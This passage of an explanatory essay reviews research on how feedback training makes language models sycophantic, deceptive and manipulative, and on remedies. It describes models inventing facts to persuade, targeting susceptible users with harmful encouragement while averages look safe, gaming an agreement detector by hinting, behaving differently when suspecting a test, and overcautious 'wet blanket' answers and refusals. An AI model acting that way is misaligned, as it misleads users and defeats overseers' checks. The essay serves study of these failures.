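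Misleading raters doesn't require intent. Suppose 1% of the base policy's comments on poems cite an invented rule of metre, and these comments score one point higher than the rest because raters find them scholarly. Training at β = 3 raises their share to 17%, whether or not the model could have recognised the rule as false.

An assistant can also treat susceptible users differently without intending to, because its answers always depend on what each user writes. It can change a user's taste without planning to if training rewarded conversations in which people's tastes happened to shift. A deliberate attempt to fool raters would be adversarial Goodhart, but selection by reward alone can produce the same behaviour.

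An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because training may be too short or the behaviour too rare for the algorithm to find. A system that planned its influence would probably act on the incentive more reliably, so intent still helps predict what a system will do.

### Answers that look better than they are

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training on human approval can make raters more approving of answers and more often wrong about them, while the answers become hardly any more correct.

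El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for a similar effect where messages compete for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages, and each model learned from the messages that the majority preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the original product description, candidate biography or news article.

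The table shows results for the one of the two training methods that produced larger gains on average. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model's messages no more than the untrained model's.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
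| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. The most striking figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. The abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased deception by only 5.7%.

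Deception can't explain most of the gains. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were deceptive rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would have added only 0.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed much of the deception, most of the deception was probably a by-product. The audience chose the messages it liked and had no product description to check them against.

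El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. This supports using the simulated audience to predict what sells, but it doesn't show whether real buyers would notice a false claim.

### Training to change minds

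Developers can also reward a model directly for how much it changes a person's opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their study, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. Separately, they trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations. They also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which OpenAI had post-trained differently. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

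| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (no clear effect) | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Best-of-12 is mild optimisation, with a divergence from the original model of at most 1.6 nats. It still raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the older GPT-4o. On commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection among them to make much difference.

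The more factual claims a model made, the more persuasive it tended to be, and the reward model gave higher scores to replies with more claims. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate. But telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. As in El and Zou's experiment, the false claims seem to have been a by-product of the optimisation and not the reason it worked.

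People's reactions did little to discourage this by-product. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models that had been instructed to persuade, but not trained to, changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

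A reward fitted to such changes would therefore penalise errors very little. A persuasive AI can still be accurate, though. Accuracy varied widely in the 2026 experiments, and some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

Training for persuasion does not always work either. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive. Preference optimisation on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments then added only 0.03, which could be due to chance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found the reverse for imitation and reward models. The two studies differed in their data and training methods, and Dalmiere and colleagues used written texts instead of conversations.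 They also had about 167 people per group, so they could have missed a modest gain.

### Deception or error?

Heavier optimisation can produce far more falsehood, at least with a simulated audience. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical criminal trials in London. A small model acted as prosecutor and was supposed to use only the evidence on record. A larger model acted as juror and reported how strongly it believed the defendant should be convicted. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on the change in that belief.

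A sceptical juror initially put the chance that the defendant was guilty at 10%. The untrained prosecutor raised this by 49 percentage points and the trained one by 86. Training also increased invented claims from about one per case to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from invention. The trained models invented more claims even when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

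Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutor recognised its inventions as false by asking models whether each claim they had invented was a true fact about the case. Sometimes a model correctly said no, so the researchers counted the claim as deception, and sometimes it accepted the claim as evidence, so they counted it as hallucination. Versions from later in training were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same inventions as false. They were also worse when asked during the argument than outside it.

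Even the correct answers don't establish intent as Carroll, Chan and colleagues define it, because a model that can identify a false claim when asked may not have considered whether the claim was true when writing it. The wrong answers show more clearly that an incentive to mislead can influence a model that doesn't recognise its own falsehoods.

### Treating susceptible users differently

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to single out certain users. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour.

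| Type of conversation | What tended to earn good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

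Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though it often went directly against the model's safety training. Another model family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the same pattern at sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

Real users probably wouldn't all reward an assistant for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users in the therapy-style conversations. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while behaving properly with the other 98%. The users' background descriptions suggested who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions left out this information.

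The formula for the ideal policy shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose the base policy encourages a harmful wish 1% of the time. Encouragement scores two points higher than responsible advice with 2% of users, and two points lower with everyone else. If the assistant couldn't tell the groups apart, encouragement would score 1.92 points lower on average, and training at β = 2 would reduce it to about 0.02% of replies.

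An assistant that can tell the groups apart can learn to treat each one differently. The same training raises encouragement from 1% to 36% of replies to susceptible users and almost eliminates it for everyone else. Across all users, the rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the assistant had become safer. The size of the susceptible group doesn't affect how the assistant treats its members, as long as training includes enough of them for the assistant to learn the difference.

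Williams and colleagues similarly found that scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, even when every user had rewarded harmful behaviour. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

Safeguards had mixed effects. Adding ordinary safety data during training improved scores on the safety tests but reduced harmful behaviour only slightly, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings but taught it to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

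The trained models' written reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for users, and sometimes showed a willingness to deceive them for their own benefit. This could be evidence of intent, but written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

### Would this happen with real users?

The experiment's main limit is that all its users were simulated. The researchers decided in advance who would reward harmful answers, and they describe the set-up for advice on risky actions as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a few real users give such feedback. Some seem to, since Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or judgement. But clicks from real users might be too rare or inconsistent for a model to learn whom to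 target.

Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from real people. In one condition, the reward model had access to participants' demographic details, political views and reasons for their opinions. Neither this nor simpler kinds of personalisation raised persuasion by more than one percentage point, and the average gain was 0.4 points. Other studies have had different results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites Matz and colleagues, who found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

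A small average gain doesn't rule out strong effects on a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of participants by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.4 points, the same average gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues observed. Their experiments also measured changes in political opinion and didn't test whether a model learned to harm the people who would reward it.

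Using paid annotators reduces the risk that a model will learn to single out gullible people, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can still learn to mislead annotators in general.

### Changing a taste and then satisfying it

Most feedback training assumes that people's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI can change the preferences people use to judge it.

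For example, suppose an assistant comments on one poem a week for two weeks. At first the poet gives a critique 6 points and praise 4, because she wants to improve. If she gets praise in the first week, her taste changes, and from then on she gives praise 10 points and a critique 2. The table compares two courses of action by three standards.

| Course | Her ratings at the time | Both weeks judged by her first taste | Both weeks judged by her final taste |
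|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then critique | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Praise, then praise | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

An assistant trained to maximise the total of her ratings would praise her in both weeks. The praise loses two points in the first week, while it shifts her taste, and gains four in the second, when her new taste favours it. Judged by her original taste, the praise was a mistake that left her four points worse off, but judged by her final taste, it was an excellent decision. She is rating the same two comments in both cases, so more accurate ratings wouldn't settle which verdict is right.

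The numbers also don't show whether the change was good for her. Suppose the assistant recommends poems instead of commenting on hers. She gives a familiar ballad 6 points and a difficult modern poem 4. After a week of difficult poems, she gives them 10 and ballads 2. The table would be the same, but most people would call this an education. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say of their own examples that an objectionable influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

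Judging everything by the earlier preference can trap people, though it may seem the safer choice. If the poet was already dependent on praise when she came to the assistant, it would have to keep praising her even after she had outgrown that dependence. This standard can also push people into lives they dislike. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would urge him on until he succeeded, and he would then hate the life it had helped him reach.

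Judging by the later preference has the opposite weakness, because any influence that leaves people easier to please counts as good. Ordinary RLHF resembles this standard, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. A single answer can both change a preference and satisfy it, for example by persuading the poet that criticism spoils a writer's natural voice and then praising her poem.

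Training for shorter-term rewards sometimes helps. If each week counted separately, the assistant would choose the critique in the first week, because it earns 6 points instead of 4, and the poet's taste would never change. But this doesn't prevent influence that raises the reward immediately, and it leaves out harms that appear later, such as the distrust that builds up when a website keeps showing clickbait. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over as many as ten turns of conversation, but the training was unstable and didn't significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two turns.

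The evidence that AI can change opinions in the short term is stronger than the evidence that it permanently changes what people want. The *Science* experiments on quarrels had no follow-up, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those people, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They had only a limited number of conversations, though, whereas many people use an assistant every day.

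Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight standards for judging an AI that can change people's preferences, and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious standards allows an assistant to act only if the result is at least as good as having no assistant, judged by every preference the user might come to have. If the poet would otherwise have received honest critiques from friends, this standard rules out flattering her. But if she would otherwise have kept reading ballads, it also rules out introducing her to difficult poems, because by her original taste two weeks of difficult poems are worth 8 points and two weeks of ballads are worth 12.

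## Ways to change the target, and what each costs

Developers have to train an assistant on some standard, and every standard has faults. They can train less hard on the reward, correct it, combine it with other rewards, collect a different kind of feedback, or write down what they want. Each remedy removes some errors but makes training depend on a new proxy.

### Training less hard

The obvious remedy for overoptimisation is to lower β or stop training early. Meta adopted a version of this when it began aiming for modest win rates. But this approach weakens every effect of training, including the good ones.

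Suppose 20% of the base policy's comments on poems are insightful and 30% are flattering, and the two traits are independent. Insight adds two points to a comment's reward, and flattery adds one.

| β | Insightful comments | Flattering comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 65% | 54% |
| 2 | 93% | 76% |

At β = 0.5, flattery has increased only a little, but most comments still lack insight. If developers want 93% of comments to be insightful, 76% will be flattering, because changing β can't increase insight without also increasing flattery.

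Staying close to the base policy helps only if that policy's behaviour is acceptable, so the base policy becomes the new proxy. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it went back to a March 2025 version that also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

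Developers also need a way to decide when to stop training. If they track only approval, they will see no reason to stop while flattery is still raising it.

### Penalising agreement

A penalty on agreement targets the part of the reward that favours flattery. Shapira and colleagues start from a constraint: when a user holds a false belief, the trained policy must not agree with her more often than the base policy did. Of all the policies that meet this constraint, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that developers can get it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

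λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀) / β)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward of agreeing answers multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ), which returns the odds to their starting value. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer, so the penalty is zero.

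If agreement always earns one extra point, the penalty is one point at any β. In the earlier example where one correction in a hundred was outstanding, the penalty is 0.83 points at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2, and zero by β = 3. Developers who change the optimisation pressure therefore have to recalculate the penalty.

The penalty leaves much of ordinary training intact. It lowers the scores of all agreeing answers to a prompt by the same amount, so training still favours clearer answers, both among those that agree and among those that don't. It also doesn't reduce existing sycophancy, so a base policy that agrees with 30% of false claims will still agree with 30% of them after training.

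Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that holds the average rate of agreement steady, but agreement can still be much higher on some prompts than on others. In the earlier example, the reward favoured agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest. A single penalty of 0.47 points at β = 5 keeps the average at 30%, but the assistant still agrees 86% of the time on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement.

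The penalty also requires a detector to recognise agreement during training. This could be another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that detects agreement from the model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that any detector will make mistakes, partly because people and models often express agreement indirectly, and that training against the detector may exploit those mistakes.

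For example, suppose the base policy openly endorses a false claim 20% of the time, hints at agreement 10% of the time, and corrects the user otherwise. Both kinds of agreement earn an extra point, but the detector catches only open endorsement. With a one-point penalty on detected answers and β = 5, open endorsement falls to 1% of answers and hinted agreement rises to 94%. Measured by the detector alone, agreement would seem to have almost disappeared.

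Developers must also know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement can produce needless disagreement. Suppose the base policy agrees with correct claims 90% of the time, and agreement earns one extra point. A two-point penalty at β = 5 would reduce agreement with these correct claims to 6%. Unearned praise is even harder to penalise because it is hard to measure.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their minimal penalty in training, and they leave it to future work to measure how much more of the benefit of preference training the penalty preserves than cruder methods do. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

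### Several rewards, with limits on some

Most developers already combine several rewards, which protects against the faults of any one of them. But the protection depends on how they weight each reward, as OpenAI learned from its GPT-4o update.

Developers can make the result less sensitive to the weights by limiting some quantities instead of adding them all together. Suppose again that agreement scores one point lower than a correction on the primary signal and two points higher on clicks, and that the base policy agrees 30% of the time. The table shows how often the assistant agrees after training at β = 5, with and without a 30% cap on agreement.

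| Weight on clicks | Agreement without the limit | Agreement with the limit | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21% | 21% | 0 |
| 40% | 54% | 30% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 84% | 30% | 0.5 |

The penalty is the same λ as before. A fixed penalty of 0.2 would fail if someone later raised the weight on clicks to 50%, but a limit makes the penalty grow to match.

Limits work only for qualities that developers measure, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. Training also tends to push a quantity up to its limit, so a small error in measuring it can affect every answer near that limit.

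Someone must also decide where to set the limits, and strict ones rule out a lot. In Meta's experiment with hearts, a minimum helpfulness score of 1.5 would have excluded both versions trained to earn more hearts. Whether that would have been the right choice depends on how much users benefit from a friendlier tone and how much from extra helpfulness, and neither score measures those benefits.

### Asking someone else, or asking later

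Another approach is to change who gives the feedback. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, ratings from people who didn't write the prompts should produce less sycophancy. But this would address only one source of flattery, because these raters may still choose the kinder answer on the user's behalf.

Independent raters also know less about what the user needs. A stranger who compares two comments on a poem has no pride in the poem, but doesn't know whether the poet is about to submit it to a magazine or wrote it for her grandmother's birthday. Training would then depend on the rater's guess about what would help the poet.

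Asking for ratings later addresses a different gap, between approval and benefit. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the value of advice usually depends on what happens after someone acts on it. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict the outcome, and the advice can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic.

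Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice would be unethical. Liang and colleagues instead use a language model to simulate what the user would do and how it would turn out, then show the result to the rater before she judges the conversation. The simulator uses the facts of the case rather than the assistant's claims about them, so an assistant can't improve the simulated outcome of a purchase by exaggerating the product's merits.

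The researchers tested this with shopping advice, restaurant recommendations and course advising. In the shopping task, a chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers, the outcomes and the feedback, and the researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of its comparisons. They scored each purchase by its actual value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, an unsuitable product −1, and a suitable product up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

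When simulated customers gave a chatbot feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although none did. When the customers gave feedback after seeing the outcome, satisfaction and value both rose.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated their chatbot on a five-point scale right after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

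| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Honesty hardly lowered the second chatbot's immediate ratings. A company that compared the two chatbots only by those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

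This evidence is strong, but it covers only a narrow kind of advice. The participants were shopping for products that met requirements the researchers had given them, and they learned within minutes whether a product had the right feature. The effect on general sycophancy was small. On one benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate feedback 70.0%, and the version trained on simulated outcomes 66.7%.

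The simulator becomes the new proxy that training optimises. For the poet, it would have to predict whether criticism will improve her next poem or make her give up writing. If it were too optimistic about self-publishing, training could teach the assistant to recommend it to everyone, without needing to deceive them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events will need more adaptive simulations. Even accurately simulated outcomes can mislead raters, as when reassurance about a mole happens to turn out well.

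### Written principles and the power to stop a release

If raters' preferences cause sycophancy, developers could rely less on them. Shapira and colleagues think their results support training on explicit rules, or on judgements by other models, so that an assistant doesn't inherit raters' biases. For example, a company might write a rule that praise should be proportional to merit, and have people or models choose the answer that best follows it.

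Written principles let people read the target and argue about it, which a reward model does not. But a judge still has to interpret the principles, and that interpretation becomes the new proxy. A judge who applies the principle about praise must first decide how good the poem is, and may find the clumsy poem as charming as the raters did. Principles can also encourage agreement. For example, a model asked to write grading instructions for social harmony told judges to avoid contentious corrections.

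Anthropic relies heavily on written principles but still uses human preferences. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes post-training intended to align the model with a document called Claude's constitution. The company also pays crowd workers to choose between answers.

Principles can apply to release decisions as well as to training. A company can let experienced testers block a model that seems wrong to them even when its scores look good. Their judgement is useful partly because the model hasn't been trained to satisfy it.

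OpenAI had testers like these in April 2025, but they couldn't block the update. According to The Decoder, one version of GPT-4o won the company's A/B tests because users returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found that version too sycophantic in what it called a "vibe check", but management released it anyway. OpenAI's own account describes a less clear warning.

A veto delays good releases as well as bad ones, and makes both depend on the taste of a few testers who may not resemble the users. If a company keeps producing new versions until its testers approve one, it is selecting for whatever pleases them. This is much weaker optimisation than training on their ratings, but it can still favour a model whose faults they miss.

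### What companies say they aim for

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't aim to hold people's attention. It cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users have done what they came to do. It also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a better target than conversation length. They would favour the assistant that fixed the poet's ninth line in three turns over the one that took twelve. But they are still a proxy, since people may come back because an assistant solved their problem or because it praised them. If The Decoder's account is right, return visits favoured the update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

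TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that OpenAI's March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 aimed to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as ending an answer by promising three more things the user ought to know. A reward for continued conversation would favour such endings whether or not the three things were useful.

Anthropic describes its aims in terms of character and the user's interests. Its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include scores for whether a model supports users' flourishing and their ability to make their own decisions. These qualities are closer to benefit than a thumbs-up is, but another AI model assigns the scores by reading transcripts, without following users' lives.

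Meta's stated goal for its AI characters was to increase engagement, a goal that may suit entertainment products better than products that give advice.

### Has sycophancy fallen?

Anthropic measures sycophancy by having one AI model test another. For Sonnet 5, released at the end of June 2026, an investigator model played users in about 2,900 sessions based on some 1,450 scenario descriptions, and sometimes gave Sonnet 5 real software tools. A separate judge model scored each transcript on several dozen qualities. The company cautions that the absolute scores depend on the choice of scenarios and that the results are mainly useful for comparing models.

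On this test, Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. It also did better on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or a developer's instructions. Sonnet 5 contradicted its stated belief on 3.1% of prompts, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6.

The trend isn't uniform. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, contradicted itself on 8.6% of the MASK prompts, compared with 4.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 was also somewhat more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to follow instructions to mislead users, for example by promoting a product without revealing that a developer had asked it to. A model can therefore become less flattering without becoming harder to use for manipulation.

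Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model misleads users at a rate similar to or lower than that of other recent Claude models. When a user pushes it to accept a claim it can identify as false, it gives in more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview, but less often than the company's other recent models.

Anthropic measured sycophancy differently for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. For Sonnet 5, it defined sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. For Opus 5, it changed the definition to excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and also changed the scenarios, the investigators and the judge. Comparisons within each card are reasonable, but a difference in scores between the two cards could reflect the change in method rather than a change in behaviour.

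Anthropic says that, with marked exceptions, the evaluations for Opus 5 don't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training. This makes the model less likely to have learned to satisfy the tests themselves. But a model may still behave differently when it recognises a test. In about 6% of transcripts, Sonnet 5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested, and its internal activations differed between fully simulated scenarios and real use.

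*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, adds that the evaluating models mostly come from the same family as the model under test. If these models share a blind spot, such as treating polite evasion as honesty, their ratings will agree and the error will be missed. The critique concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

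In 2026, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison. Users often have no way to check the answers they get on either subject.

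The classifier checked for willingness to push back, firmness when challenged, proportionate praise and frankness. These are sensible proxies, but an assistant that refuses to change its mind will look firm even when the user has pointed out a real mistake.

Independent tests, such as Naveed and Fain's experiment and the *Science* study of 11 models, are less encouraging. These two indicate that sycophancy remains common, but they can't show whether it has fallen, because neither tracked successive versions of one model under the same conditions.

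### What users may have paid for it

Some people who tried Sonnet 5 before its release, both inside and outside Anthropic, found it less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and less warm in personal conversations. Internal testers also complained that it was preachy and hedged too much on factual questions.

In the automated tests, warmth did not improve, and there was a slight increase in what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The company says this may be linked to the fall in sycophancy. But Sonnet 5 differs from Sonnet 4.6 in many ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

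Opus 5 was slightly more condescending than other recent models, which its testers also noticed, especially in early versions. They also reported dramatic retractions and unprompted apologies for earlier answers. Showy confessions of mistakes may be an overdone display of honesty, which is perhaps why Anthropic added contrition to its definition of sycophancy.

Sonnet 5 shows little sign of a general loss of usefulness. It outperformed Sonnet 4.6 in coding, search and professional tasks, and scored higher for acting in the user's interest. On a test of factual knowledge, it declined to answer 26.6% of questions, compared with 5.7% for Mythos 5, but it also gave fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.6 (26.5% against 35.0%). Anthropic suspects that problems in the training run may explain part of this pattern.

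Users may still think a less warm assistant is worse, as Naveed and Fain's participants seem to have done with the version that put accuracy first. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back customisable personalities and a warmer tone in October 2025, after adding stricter safeguards to GPT-5.

Warmth can in principle be separated from flattery, but developers who measure only flattery may lose warmth without noticing. If they measure only disagreement, they may mistake contrariness for honesty, because an assistant that disputed everything would get a perfect score on a test in which every user is wrong. To detect over-correction, a test must also include users who are right and poems that deserve praise.
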